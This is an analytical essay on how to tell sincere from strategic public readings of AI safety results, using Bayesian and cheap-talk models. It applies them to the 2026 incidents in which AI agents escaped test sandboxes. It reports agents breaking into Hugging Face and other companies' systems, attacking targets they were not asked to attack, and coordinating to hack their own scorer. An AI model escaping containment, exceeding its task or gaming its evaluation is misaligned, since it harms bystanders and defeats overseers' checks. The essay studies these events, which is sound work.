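# Telling sincere disagreement from strategic interpretation when AI labs read safety results in public

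## What separates a sincere reading of a safety result from a strategic one?

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, build the most capable AI systems. These companies, known as labs, test their systems for dangerous behaviour, and they or outside testers often publish the results. For example, they may report that a model deceived its examiners, or that an agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) escaped its test environment. Everyone may accept the facts of such a case and still disagree about how much danger it reveals, as rival developers did in 2026 after AI agents broke out of their tests.

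AI labs also sell AI, raise money and lobby governments, so listeners have reason to doubt what they say about risk in either direction. A lab that calls its technology dangerous may be advertising its power or seeking rules that smaller competitors can't afford, while one that calls the danger overblown may be protecting sales or resisting those rules. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* (2026) describes an example of the first case. Within about two weeks, Anthropic called for a coordinated slowdown or pause, OpenAI's leaders proposed an international body with the power to slow development, and both companies filed confidentially to go public. The article offers a charitable reading, that the labs believe their warnings and want limits that would bind competitors too, and an uncharitable one, that the warnings protect their reputations without requiring them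 to give anything up. Both readings fit every fact in the article. This is an identification problem, because more evidence of the same kind can't decide between them.

### Findings, readings, beliefs and policies

A *finding* is a safety result or incident whose basic facts are available to all parties. A *reading* is what a lab or its leader publicly says the finding shows about risk. The speaker's *belief* is the probability he would give if his only incentive were to be right. A *policy preference* is what he wants done about the risk, such as a pause, a licensing law or no action.

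People can disagree about AI policy while agreeing about the risk. Suppose the heads of two labs both put the chance of an AI catastrophe in the next decade at 5%. One wants governments to license large training runs, because a licence would bind her competitors as well. The other opposes licences because he expects them to hold back careful developers and leave careless ones abroad untouched. They will testify on opposite sides of the same bill even though they agree about the danger. It would be a mistake to infer from their testimony that he thinks AI is safe, or that she thinks it more dangerous than he does.

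Two speakers may read a safety result differently because they believe different things, which is *sincere divergence*. Or a speaker may have chosen a reading for its effect on an audience, whatever he believes, which is *strategic interpretation*.

### Where opposed readings come from

Two speakers may have started with different priors, meaning the probabilities they gave to the danger before the finding. They may disagree about how much the finding should change those probabilities, or even in which direction. One of them may hold a *motivated belief*, a sincere belief shaped by what benefits or comforts him. And one may *slant*, reporting a higher or lower risk than he believes.

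A person can disparage a study and still learn from it, so a lab's public criticism of a rival's method is a poor guide to whether its staff have changed their minds. In *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) gave 48 undergraduates, some for capital punishment and some against, two purported studies, one suggesting that the death penalty deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. Each camp found the study that supported its view more convincing, a pattern known as biased assimilation, and each reported that its views had hardened. In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the design with 118 people online and found the same bias in the ratings. The evidence for hardening was weaker, because the original experiment had no control group and relied on people's own account of how far their views had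 moved. When Guess and Coppock randomly varied which studies people read, both camps moved in the direction of the evidence.

Even real polarization need not be a sign of bias. Benoît and Dubra (2019), in *Apparent Bias*, argue that people who reason correctly will often move further apart after seeing the same evidence, and their main illustration resembles a contained AI incident. In 1991 Plous had supporters and opponents of nuclear deterrence read about a false alarm that put the United States on a heightened war footing for three minutes, until officials saw the error. Supporters came away thinking deterrence safer and opponents thinking it less safe. Whether a caught malfunction is good news depends on whether safety rests more on the primary system or on the safeguards behind it, a side question that Benoît and Dubra call the ancillary matter. A caught malfunction is more probable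 in a world where deterrence is safe if safeguards matter most, and in a world where deterrence is unsafe if the primary system matters most. They call such evidence equivocal, and people who answer the side question differently will move in opposite directions when they apply Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability.

The people who already trusted deterrence also trusted safeguards, which Benoît and Dubra attribute to earlier near misses. Someone who knew of past false alarms and thought safeguards decisive would already have supported deterrence, and another near miss would strengthen his support. On this model, the sharpest splits occur among experts who know the same evidence and then receive more of a familiar kind. Researchers at rival labs fit that description rather well. Two labs can also move apart even if earlier evidence hadn't divided them, as long as they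 disagree about whether safeguards are decisive. Opposite reactions to an agent that escaped and was quickly shut down are therefore weak evidence of bad faith.

This defence has limits. *Polarization is not (standard) Bayesian* points out that people exposed to mixed evidence can often predict their own polarization, which a standard Bayesian can't do. A Bayesian who expects tomorrow's evidence to make him more confident, on average, should already be more confident today. A lab is therefore suspect if it would count every outcome in its favour. A reassuring lab might say that a caught escape proves the safeguards work and that a clean test proves the model is safe. An alarmed lab might say that an escape proves the danger and that a clean test proves the model knew it was being watched. Either lab can defend one of its two claims, but a lab that makes both is doing something other than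 ordinary learning. The cause could still be motive, slant or bad reasoning.

### Motivated belief

Bénabou and Tirole (2016), in *Mindful Economics*, describe motivated beliefs as the product of a trade-off, usually unconscious, between accuracy and desirability. Of the experiments they report, one by Babcock and colleagues is closest to the labs' situation. Pairs of subjects, one representing the plaintiff and the other the defendant, received the same case file from a lawsuit over a traffic accident and had an incentive to predict the judge's ruling accurately. The two sides' predictions differed widely when subjects knew their roles before reading the file, and far less when they learned them afterwards. Lab employees resemble the subjects who knew their roles first, because they have taken the job, and often received shares, before any particular finding comes out.

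Arguing for a position also changes what people believe. *persuasion and self persuasion* (2020) summarises an earlier experiment in which people who learned that they could earn money by persuading others grew more confident in their own performance on a test, as measured by bets. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) found a smaller effect of the same kind at international debating competitions, which assign sides at random. Debaters came to believe in the side they had drawn, and a tenfold increase in the reward for accuracy did not remove the effect. A spokesman who starts out slanting a result may therefore end up sincerely believing what he says about it.

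Expertise doesn't seem to protect against this. Bénabou and Tirole cite studies in which the people who scored highest on reasoning and numeracy tests were more prone to self-serving interpretation on ideologically charged questions, though less prone on neutral ones. Motives can favour alarm as well as reassurance. A researcher with valuable shares has a reason to think the product safe, but a colleague who built a career on warning of danger also has a reason to think the warnings right. Bénabou and Tirole describe a general demand for consistency, the wish to find that one judged correctly from the start, which could influence either of them.

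### Splitting a reading into its parts

A little arithmetic shows how much a public reading leaves open. Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it isn't, so a probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. By Bayes' rule, the odds after a finding equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the finding is if the danger is real than if it isn't. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, as Arbital's *Bayes' rule* explains. A public report needs one more term:

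**reported log-odds = prior log-odds + weight of evidence + slant**

The weight of evidence is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. A speaker's belief combines the prior and this weight, and slant is whatever the speaker adds to or subtracts from that belief in public. Motivated belief has no separate term because it affects the prior and the weight.

Suppose that after a finding, lab A reports a 20% risk of catastrophe and lab B reports 2%. (All figures here are invented.) In natural log-odds these are about −1.4 and −3.9, so the gap is about 2.5. Any of the following accounts would produce that gap, apart from rounding.

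| Source of the gap | Lab A, reporting 20% | Lab B, reporting 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Priors | Prior of 11%; the finding doubles the odds; no slant | Prior of 1%; the finding doubles the odds; no slant |
| Weight of evidence | Prior of 4%; the finding multiplies the odds by six; no slant | Prior of 4%; the finding roughly halves the odds; no slant |
| Slant | Believes 6%; overstates by 1.4 | Believes 6%; understates by 1.1 |

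Mixtures of these explanations fit equally well. Both labs might believe 2%, with only A slanting its reading, or both might believe 20%, with only B slanting. One observed number can't separate three unknown differences, so it gives no more reason to suspect A of slanting than B.

An obvious remedy is to compare each lab's reports before and after the finding. Suppose A went from 10% to 20%, while B went from 3% to 2%. In log-odds, A rose by 0.8 and B fell by 0.4. Subtracting a lab's first report from its second removes its prior, which is in both, and leaves the weight of the evidence plus any change in slant. If the slant stayed fixed, A took the finding as bad news and B took it as mildly good news, much like the two camps in Plous's experiment.

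But a serious incident changes how much a lab gains from slanting its report, because customers call and legislators schedule hearings. B's drop may be an honest response to safeguards that worked, or B may have slanted its report further to reassure customers and legislators. Each lab has now supplied two reports, which are too few to determine four unknowns: its prior, its weight of evidence, and its slant before and after the incident.

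The slant must also stay constant on the log-odds scale. If A always adds five percentage points to what it believes, then its stated move from 10% to 20% reflects a change in belief from 5% to 15%. That is a movement of 1.2 in log-odds, but the comparison shows only 0.8.

Even a perfect correction for slant would leave motivated belief in place. Little (2021), in *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent*, uses a natural model where people want both to be accurate and to reach a favoured conclusion. He shows that for every motivated reasoner in it, there is an unmotivated one who starts from a different prior and holds the same beliefs after any signal. Watching how people respond to information, even over a long period, then can't reveal who has a motive. The result depends on that model, and a purpose-built experiment can get around the difficulty. Thaler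 (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, had sources tell people that the midpoint of their own beliefs was too high or too low. A Bayesian learns nothing about a source's honesty from such a message, so any tendency to trust the welcome one more points to a motive. Thaler found that tendency on topics including immigration and climate change. The method works because the experimenter controls the message, and nobody has that control over what lab leaders learn before they speak.

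### Whose belief counts as the lab's

People in a lab can hold different beliefs about a risk, though the discussion so far has treated each lab as having one. Suppose a lab's chief executive sincerely puts a risk at 2%, the median member of its safety staff puts it at 15%, and the company publishes 2%. Measured against the chief executive's belief, the slant is zero. Measured against the safety staff's, the company has understated the risk by about 2.2 in log-odds, which is nearly as large as the gap between labs A and B. Measuring against the belief of the median employee, who may not work on safety, could give a third result.

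It seems best to judge a signed or spoken statement against the belief of the person who made it, and to treat any gap between the statement and what staff believe as a separate fact. An unsigned company document is harder to judge because the natural reference is the belief of the people who approved it, and outsiders rarely know who they were. Agreement inside a lab doesn't settle much either. Bénabou and Tirole argue that denial spreads through an organisation when colleagues who persist blindly make the bad outcome worse for everyone, and that in a hierarchy it tends to spread down from top management. Staff who agree with their chief executive may therefore have adopted his view rather than reached it independently.

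### What a regulator or a rival would do with the answer

If the disagreement is sincere, evidence can narrow it, although more evidence of the same kind may not help. Benoît and Dubra recommend informing people about the side question first. A regulator facing two honest labs would learn little from commissioning a report on another contained escape. Tests of how often monitoring catches an escape in time would be more useful, because that is what the labs disagree about.

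Such tests would do little against a deliberate slant, because the speaker's belief was never the problem. The regulator would have to change the incentive to slant, perhaps with penalties for misleading statements or with outside evaluators whose figures the lab can't edit. Motivated belief falls between the two cases. Someone with a motivated belief will accept some evidence but resist the part that threatens his stake, and a penalty for lying doesn't apply because he isn't lying. The lawsuit experiment suggests a different remedy, getting the judgement from people who read the file before they have a side.

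The stakes are more immediate for a rival lab. If A really believes in a 20% risk, its offer to slow down together may be worth taking up, but if A says 20% to win customers or favourable rules, a competitor who slows down in response may lose ground. If B privately thinks the risk is higher than the 2% it announces, a rival that believes the figure may drop precautions that B itself thinks necessary. A lab loses almost nothing by announcing either figure, so whether listeners can learn anything from it depends on how far the lab's interests overlap with theirs.

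## How did rival developers read the 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke out of tests?

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks. It meant to keep them in a sandbox, sealed off from other people's computers. According to Hindustan Times' *Zuckerberg rejects calls to slow AI boom*, the test involved hundreds of agents, some of which escaped and got into a website. The website belonged to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for developers. The agents coordinated with one another and tried to hack the system that scored their performance. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated and published its own report.

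Digital Trends' *Anthropic wants everyone to take a chill pill* reported that Anthropic's model Claude had also broken out of a supposedly sealed test and reached the systems of three real companies. On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a widely read post accusing the labs of "gambling with our lives", and the heads of the large AI companies began to answer him and one another. After this public argument had begun, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents of worrying behaviour by its models on 17 September.

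### Amodei's alarm and its endorsements

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) conceded that the July break-in was easy to dismiss because it injured nobody and did little economic damage. He was alarmed by what a more capable swarm of agents could do if it were as misaligned as the July one, meaning as ready to pursue aims that nobody gave it. He feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He was also alarmed that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors.

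He therefore proposed a policy in three steps. Each leading lab would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would seek a global arrangement. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, without waiting for its rivals.

Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reported, and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed all of Dario Amodei's plan. In the words quoted here, they didn't endorse his whole reading of the incidents either. Someone can want a slower pace without expecting a botnet by next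 summer, and Musk's three words give almost no indication of how much danger he sees.

All three men had something to gain. Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public, and xAI had recently raised $20 billion. Anthropic has since listed at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece. Amodei also wanted help with antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing to limit production. With the government's permission, the leading labs could slow down together without any of them losing its place to another.

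Altman also had an interest in how the break-in was read, though his critics made less of it. OpenAI ran the test that went wrong, and the alarming reading, that advanced agents are hard for anyone to control, was better for the company because it made the problem the whole industry's. If the break-in instead shows that OpenAI built a poor sandbox, then OpenAI was negligent and Hugging Face might have a claim against it. Amodei helped OpenAI by writing that it would be a mistake to see the incident as one company's failure, and by mentioning Anthropic's own cases, although a competitor about to sell shares might have been glad to leave the blame on OpenAI.

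### Zuckerberg, Huang and LeCun

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, replied in a post on 15 September without naming Amodei. Zuckerberg (2026) argued that each lab already has enough reason to be careful, because people won't use agents that don't do what they ask, and a lab whose models cause harm faces "significant liability". He noted that Meta had held back its own agent, Muse, for some months to work on security, and hadn't asked anyone else to do the same.

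The post doesn't mention the break-ins. It states a policy preference and only implies a view of the risk. Zuckerberg's argument about users doesn't fit the July case well, because Hugging Face wasn't using OpenAI's agents when they attacked it, and a developer could please every customer and still harm bystanders. Liability does cover bystanders, but only up to what a company can pay, and the damage Amodei imagined might exceed that. The post is therefore consistent with two explanations. Zuckerberg may think the worst case is much smaller than Amodei does, which would mean they disagree about risk. Or he may accept a similar worst case but have more faith in courts and competition.

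Zuckerberg has an interest in opposing a licensing system, which would be awkward for Meta because it releases open-weight models that anyone can download and run, and that it can't recall. A Townhall columnist calls Meta the competitor most exposed to the rules that Anthropic wants (*Against AI Regulatory Capture*, 2026). Thomas, reporting for Reuters, noted that Zuckerberg was presenting Meta as a responsible developer only weeks after it had agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims that it designed its social networks to addict children. The settlement could explain his position in two ways, since it left him with a reputation to repair and recent experience of how much liability can cost.

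Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies use. In an interview on 18 September, reported in CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*, he said there was a "0% chance" that 2030 would be the end of the world, and that scaring people was irresponsible. He thought existing laws on liability and on breaking into computers were sufficient. He was rejecting Coxon's claim that people at the labs believe AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. That claim is far stronger than anything Amodei concluded from the July incident, so someone could reject it and still expect the botnet.

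When Huang put the probability at zero, he was probably speaking loosely, as people do on television, and privately thinks it is small. Taken literally, his answer describes a belief that no safety result could ever change, because Bayes' rule updates a probability by multiplying it, and zero multiplied by anything is still zero. The interview doesn't show whether his private figure is one in a thousand or one in a billion.

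A slowdown might reduce demand for AI chips, which Nvidia's market value depends on. CBS News put that value at $5.3 trillion, the highest in the world. Amodei also supports tighter limits on selling advanced chips to China, where Huang wants to sell more of them. Huang's position also matched that of President Donald Trump, who had rejected new rules and was about to host Huang at a White House dinner for China's leader. The Next Web reported that Nvidia had confirmed in early September that it was buying Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack.

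Of the sceptics, Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his part in inventing modern AI, came closest to giving a rival reading of the incident itself. He told Fortune that he had "zero concerns" about the rogue agents. *'I think he's completely deluded'* (Constantin, 2026) reports his explanation that the agents did exactly what their makers had asked, and got out because the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed". LeCun's company, AMI Labs in Paris, is building world models, a type of AI meant to learn how physical surroundings behave. He gains if buyers conclude that the best-known American labs are careless and their leaders foolish.

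Amodei and LeCun differ on a question that evidence could address. Amodei wrote that the agents attacked targets they hadn't been asked to attack. LeCun seems to mean that a system told to score well in a hacking contest, and left with a way out of the test, will hack whatever helps its score. A critic in The Indian Express' *The AI apocalypse is a marketing trick* (2026) gives much the same account and blames badly defined limits. If LeCun and the critic are right, a tighter sandbox and a clearer instruction would fix most of the problem. If Amodei is right, the gap in the sandbox only exposed a tendency that will matter more as the agents improve.

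In Benoît and Dubra's model, disagreement on a side question like this can lead honest people who see the same evidence to move in opposite directions. Testers could examine the question by giving similar agents a clear order to stay inside, leaving an apparent exit within a larger sealed environment, and counting how many go through it. LeCun's account predicts few escapes, while Amodei's predicts more. A spokesman who was only choosing words for an audience would have no particular reason to want the result.

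### Hype, capture and distraction

Critics have brought three accusations against the alarmed labs. They often appear together, but they describe different schemes and call for different evidence.

Some critics call the labs' talk of danger hype that advertises the power of their technology. Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* that companies worth this much must appear to sell the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than something that could end civilization. The technology critic Paris Marx argues more harshly in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (2026) that stories of escaping agents bring in press coverage and impress investors. Gary Marcus, an academic critic of AI, called the labs' talk of slowing down "pre-IPO marketing", but he meant that they wanted to seem careful rather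 than powerful. Daily Sabah reported in June that he thought they were trying to calm a public that had turned against AI.

Serazio's version doesn't fit well with what happened in July. Breaking into a company takes skill, which might impress a buyer, but the agents also ignored the limits of their task, and a buyer would strongly object to that in software that will handle his email and accounts. Zuckerberg is on the reassuring side, but his argument that people won't use agents that don't do what they ask counts against the hype charge. LeCun called the warnings bad marketing. If he meant that they put customers off, that is a reason to doubt that their purpose was sales. These objections don't refute Marcus's version, since a frightened public might well prefer the lab that admits the danger and promises to be careful.

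Critics who accuse an established company of regulatory capture claim that it wants rules because they will hurt its competitors more. After Amodei's essay appeared, David Sacks, Trump's former chief adviser on AI, accused the labs of trying to form a "cartel" and denied that METR was independent, citing its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. The Townhall columnist adds that an audit costs roughly the same for any company. If it costs $20 million a year (an invented figure), a company with revenue of $20 billion spends 0.1% of its revenue on it, while a start-up with revenue of $50 million spends 40%. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the American competition regulator, said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for regulation.

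The strength of the charge depends largely on who would have to comply. Amodei's first essay asked for evaluators at frontier companies, those building the most capable models, so a start-up that trains no such model would be unaffected. The charge is stronger if the rules also reach companies trying to catch up, or if the evaluators come from a small circle close to Anthropic. Hot Air raised the second point again in December, after *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation with mandatory testing and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. These points are worth raising about a bill, but they are weak evidence about what Amodei believes, because a man who is truly frightened will also want rules and may prefer the ones that suit his company.

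Some hostile critics accept this. Dossier's *AI Doomers Don't Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It* accuses the alarmed camp of wanting to install itself as permanent gatekeeper, but says most of its members sincerely believe their warnings about the risk.

Some critics say that talk of future catastrophe distracts from the harm AI does now. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that people were again discussing extinction while neglecting military systems that already help to kill. ABC News published her remarks in *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging app Signal, had pointed to lost jobs and surveillance in June, and Marx has made a similar argument.

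Huang has used the same word. Ruberry (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as 'distraction'*, reports that he called fears of extinction a distraction with no basis in science. But Huang wants no new rules, while Shoker and Whittaker want people to pay more attention to what the industry is doing now, so they can't all be describing the same plot.

The charge that extinction warnings distract from present harms also holds only if public attention is fixed. That wasn't obviously true in September. The warnings gave reporters a reason to write about the hacking incidents, which are present harms, and some lawmakers called for closer oversight of the companies. Amodei's essay listed cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption alongside loss of control. Pollution and military uses may still have received less coverage than they otherwise would have, but nobody seems to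 have measured this.

Some of the accusations predate the attack on Hugging Face. Marcus made his remark about marketing in June, and by then Sacks had already accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering", according to Daily Sabah. A critic who thought in June that the labs were exaggerating for profit could take a July incident as something else for them to exaggerate, and could have taken a quiet summer as proof that there was nothing to fear. This reasoning has the same fault as that of a lab that counts every test result in its own favour.

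### The accusation in reverse

Similar charges can be made against the firms that reassure. A chip maker or a developer of open models may play down danger to protect its sales, to avoid burdensome rules, or to stay in favour with a president who calls the talk of risk a "HOAX". Few of the critics who accuse Amodei of self-interest say the same of Huang. Hong (2026) reports in *'They must be doing it for ulterior reasons'* that Huang himself has accused the alarmed leaders of acting for "ulterior reasons".

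CBS News asked Huang why Americans should trust him given his company's incentives. He answered that Nvidia's success depends on the safe use of its products, and that its value would fall otherwise. The answer is reasonable, but every company in the dispute could give it. Anthropic's shareholders would also lose money in a catastrophe. If a long-term interest in safety is enough to make Huang credible, it also makes Amodei credible, even though the two contradict each other.

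Some people also distrust Amodei because they find him too cheerful. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei feels obliged to open with AI's great promise and asserts a good outcome where he should argue for it. If Mowshowitz is right, Amodei may be understating the danger in public. Readers who are sure that Amodei slants his reports disagree about whether he overstates or understates the danger.

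### Would the plots have been foolish?

In October, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argued against all three charges in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He calls them "clearly false" and gives three reasons: experts with no tie to the companies are just as worried, the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and such plots would be "incredibly dumb".

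Alexander has good examples of worried outsiders. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI, Yoshua Bengio turned to activism the same year, and over half of the researchers in a 2024 survey gave AI at least a 10% chance of causing extinction or something comparably bad. These examples show that people can reach the alarming reading without a stake in Anthropic, so no conspiracy is needed to explain it. They don't show that a particular chief executive believes it, because an executive can repeat for money what a scientist sincerely believes. Alexander's list of people who quit their labs to raise the alarm also has a selection problem, because researchers who leave a lab feeling calm about AI don't usually announce it.

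His evidence on early warnings is more relevant to Amodei's own motives. Amodei was debating the danger of superintelligence in 2013, when he had no job in technology and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. That is hard to explain as preparation for a share sale in 2026, though it can't settle how he interprets a break-in thirteen years later.

The claim about foolishness is the most interesting of the three because it starts from the critics' own assumption that the labs follow their interests. A fair amount of evidence supports it. The warnings put Anthropic and OpenAI at odds with the president and made the competition regulator suspicious. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to create a cabinet-level agency to police AI, and a company that asks for regulation can't be sure it will get the kind it wants. The labs were also telling future customers that products like theirs might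 go out of control.

However, the warnings don't seem to have ruined anyone. Less than three months after Amodei's essay, investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, if Hot Air's figure is right. Amodei notes that a White House accord signed in September recommended steps similar to his evaluators. Neither fact proves that the warnings helped, since nobody knows what the shares would have sold for without them, but both make it hard to call the strategy obviously stupid.

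Whether a lab would gain from sounding the alarm depends heavily on guesses, as a rough calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose the alarm creates a 20% chance of favourable rules that would raise the lab's value by 10%, and a 10% chance of hostile rules that would cut it by 30%. The expected gain is 2% of the lab's value and the expected loss is 3%, so the lab would lose on average. If the chance of hostile rules is only 5%, the expected loss falls to 1.5% and the lab would gain on average. An executive could sincerely believe either estimate of that chance, and an outsider can't tell which one the executive used.

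Companies do make bad bets, so one might have tried a deliberate scheme even if it would lose money on average. Alexander's argument therefore makes such a scheme less likely, but doesn't bring its probability close to zero. The argument weakens Huang's claim of "ulterior reasons" and Sacks's claim of a "cartel" more than it weakens Serazio's account, which doesn't depend on a plot. Serazio wrote that the warnings work as a sales pitch "intentional or not" and that alarm and advertising can both be real.

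Alexander also once uses the reasoning that he criticises. After listing Hinton and Bengio, he adds in brackets that LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, "runs a $3 billion AI company" and says he isn't worried. This implies that LeCun's business interest makes his view less credible, but the same reasoning would discredit Amodei's alarm, since he runs an AI company too.

### Why a matching interest proves little

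Nearly every speaker in the dispute gave the reading that suited his company. This doesn't show that they were all acting in bad faith, because people choose companies that fit their beliefs, and much the same pattern would appear if everyone were sincere.

People's beliefs about AI can lead them to jobs and companies that then give them a financial interest in those beliefs. Someone who fears AI and wants to build it carefully is more likely to join Anthropic than a firm that dismisses the fear. Amodei writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates and that many came because of a responsible practice it was known for. He has an interest in saying so, but the general point doesn't depend on his account. The effect is even stronger among founders. If LeCun believes that his rivals are building the wrong kind of AI, it makes sense for him to start a company that builds another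 kind, which then gives him a financial reason to hold that belief.

Bayes' rule gives an idea of how much this weakens the evidence. Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that a speaker is sincere or strategic, and suppose a strategic speaker gives the reading that suits his firm 95% of the time. (Again the figures are invented.)

| How often a sincere speaker's reading suits his firm | Likelihood ratio for "strategic" | Probability of "strategic" after a match |
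|---|---|---|
| 50%, if beliefs have nothing to do with employer | 1.9 | 66% |
| 85%, if people mostly join firms that share their beliefs | 1.1 | 53% |
| 95%, if sorting is nearly complete | 1.0 | 50% |

With strong sorting, learning that a reading suits the speaker's company tells the listener almost nothing.

Critics also decide which interest explains a speaker's reading after they hear it. If Amodei had called the July break-in a harmless mishap, critics would have said that he was calming investors before a share sale. If Zuckerberg had backed a slowdown, they would have said that Meta was behind and wanted the leaders to wait for it. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI are so far ahead that others will struggle to catch up. If so, that motive would be quite plausible for Meta, and for Musk's xAI too. If Huang had sounded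 alarmed, they would have said that he was drumming up demand for secure chips. His purchase of Hugging Face could be used to explain either reading, since a buyer might play down an attack on a company he is acquiring, or play it up to show why the company needs a stronger owner.

If a critic can find a motive for every possible reading of an incident, finding one is not evidence that a firm's reading is strategic, because the likelihood ratio is 1. A critic could avoid this problem by writing down, before the next incident, which reading would benefit each firm most and how sure he is. That might not be hard for Nvidia, since it sells the chips that a slowdown would leave unsold. For Meta, which has open models to protect and is behind its rivals, he might have to admit that he doesn't know which reading would benefit it most.

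## When does talk that costs nothing carry information?

A listener can still learn from a speaker who has a motive to slant the truth, if the listener knows which way the speaker leans and roughly how far. A house buyer makes this kind of allowance for an estate agent's enthusiasm. Economists have worked out how much information a listener can recover this way from *cheap talk*, meaning statements that have no direct consequences for the speaker and that nobody can check. Most of what the labs' leaders said about the 2026 break-ins is cheap talk, including Altman's agreement with Amodei and Huang's "0% chance".

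### A lab, a regulator and a bias

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the model that most later work starts from. A sender knows something a receiver would like to know. Here the sender is a lab, the receiver is a regulator, and the unknown is the size of a risk on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely beforehand. The lab sends a message, and the regulator then decides how strict to make her rules, also from 0 to 1. She wants the strictness to equal the risk, while the lab wants it to exceed the risk by a fixed bias, b. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the strictness it wanted and the strictness the regulator chose. The message itself adds nothing to either side's loss, and both sides know b.

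A biased lab can still be honest. A lab head who shares the regulator's estimate of the danger but prefers tighter rules has a positive bias b, whether his reason is profit or principle. He may also dislike misleading the regulator. *Truth and Deception* (2026) considers a sender who wants a high price but dislikes leaving the buyer with a false belief. It finds that this is a special case of Crawford and Sobel's model, with a bias that shrinks as the dislike grows.

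If the lab has even a small bias, the regulator can't rely on exact reports. Suppose b is 0.05 and the regulator believes any number she hears. A lab that puts the risk at 0.50 wants a strictness of 0.55, so it reports 0.55. Once she expects this, she subtracts 0.05, and the lab has to report 0.60 to get what it wants. Whatever she subtracts, the lab gains by adding 0.05 more than that. As *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) notes, the lab can reveal everything in a single round only if b is zero.

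Coarse reports can survive because they make exaggeration clumsy. If the lab can say only "low", "medium" or "high", moving up a step may push the regulator further than even the lab wants. Crawford and Sobel showed that every equilibrium, meaning every pair of strategies from which neither side gains by departing, has this form. The lab divides the scale into intervals and reveals only which one the risk lies in. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel*, found mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist, but confirmed the theorem.)

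A regulator who knows only which interval the risk falls in does best to choose that interval's midpoint. A lab whose risk falls exactly on the boundary between two intervals must like the two midpoints equally, since otherwise labs just to one side of the boundary would switch messages. If the lower interval has length *l* and the upper one length *L*, the lower midpoint is *l*/2 below the boundary and the upper one is *L*/2 above it. The lab wants a strictness b above the boundary, so its preferred strictness is equally far from both midpoints when *l*/2 + b = *L*/2 − b. The upper interval must therefore be longer than the lower one by 4b.

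With b at 1/20, each interval is 0.2 longer than the one below it. Three intervals fit on the scale if the lowest has length 0.133. A fourth doesn't fit, because even if the lowest had no length, the other three would have lengths 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, which add up to more than 1. The general formula in *On the Price of Transparency* (2023) gives the same cut-offs, 0.133 and 0.467.

| Risk the lab sees | What it says | Strictness the regulator chooses |
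|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.133 | Low | 0.067 |
| 0.133 to 0.467 | Medium | 0.300 |
| 0.467 to 1 | High | 0.733 |

A lab that sees a risk of 0.5 wants a strictness of 0.55. Saying "high" gets it 0.183 more than it wants and saying "medium" gets it 0.25 less, so it says "high". The lab's alarming message covers more than half the scale, so the regulator learns rather little from it. She learns a good deal from the reassuring message, which goes against the lab's bias.

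As the bias b grows, the lab can send fewer distinct messages that carry information. *Linguistic Indirectness in Public Cheap-Talk Games* (2025) gives a maximum of three messages when b is between 1/24 and 1/12, and two when b is between 1/12 and 1/4. When b is 1/4 or more, a second message would require the upper interval to be at least as long as the whole scale plus the lower interval, which is impossible, so nothing the lab says carries any information.

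The lab gains nothing from its bias on average, because the regulator allows for it. Her average squared error is 0.083 if she hears nothing and 0.016 with the three messages. The formulas in *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), a test of language models as advisers, imply that the lab's average loss is her average squared error plus b². The lab therefore loses 0.018 with three messages, but would lose only 0.0025 if it could commit to reporting exactly. So even a biased lab has some reason to want outside evaluators whose figures it can't edit.

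The literal meaning of a message hardly matters in this model. Blume, Lai and Lim (2017), in a survey also called *Strategic Information Transmission*, point out that every sender in the highest interval might declare the maximum. Nearly all of them would be saying something false, but a listener who understood the custom would still learn which interval they were in. Huang's "0%" may likewise have been the conventional term for the lowest category, and it might mislead nobody who knows how chip executives talk.

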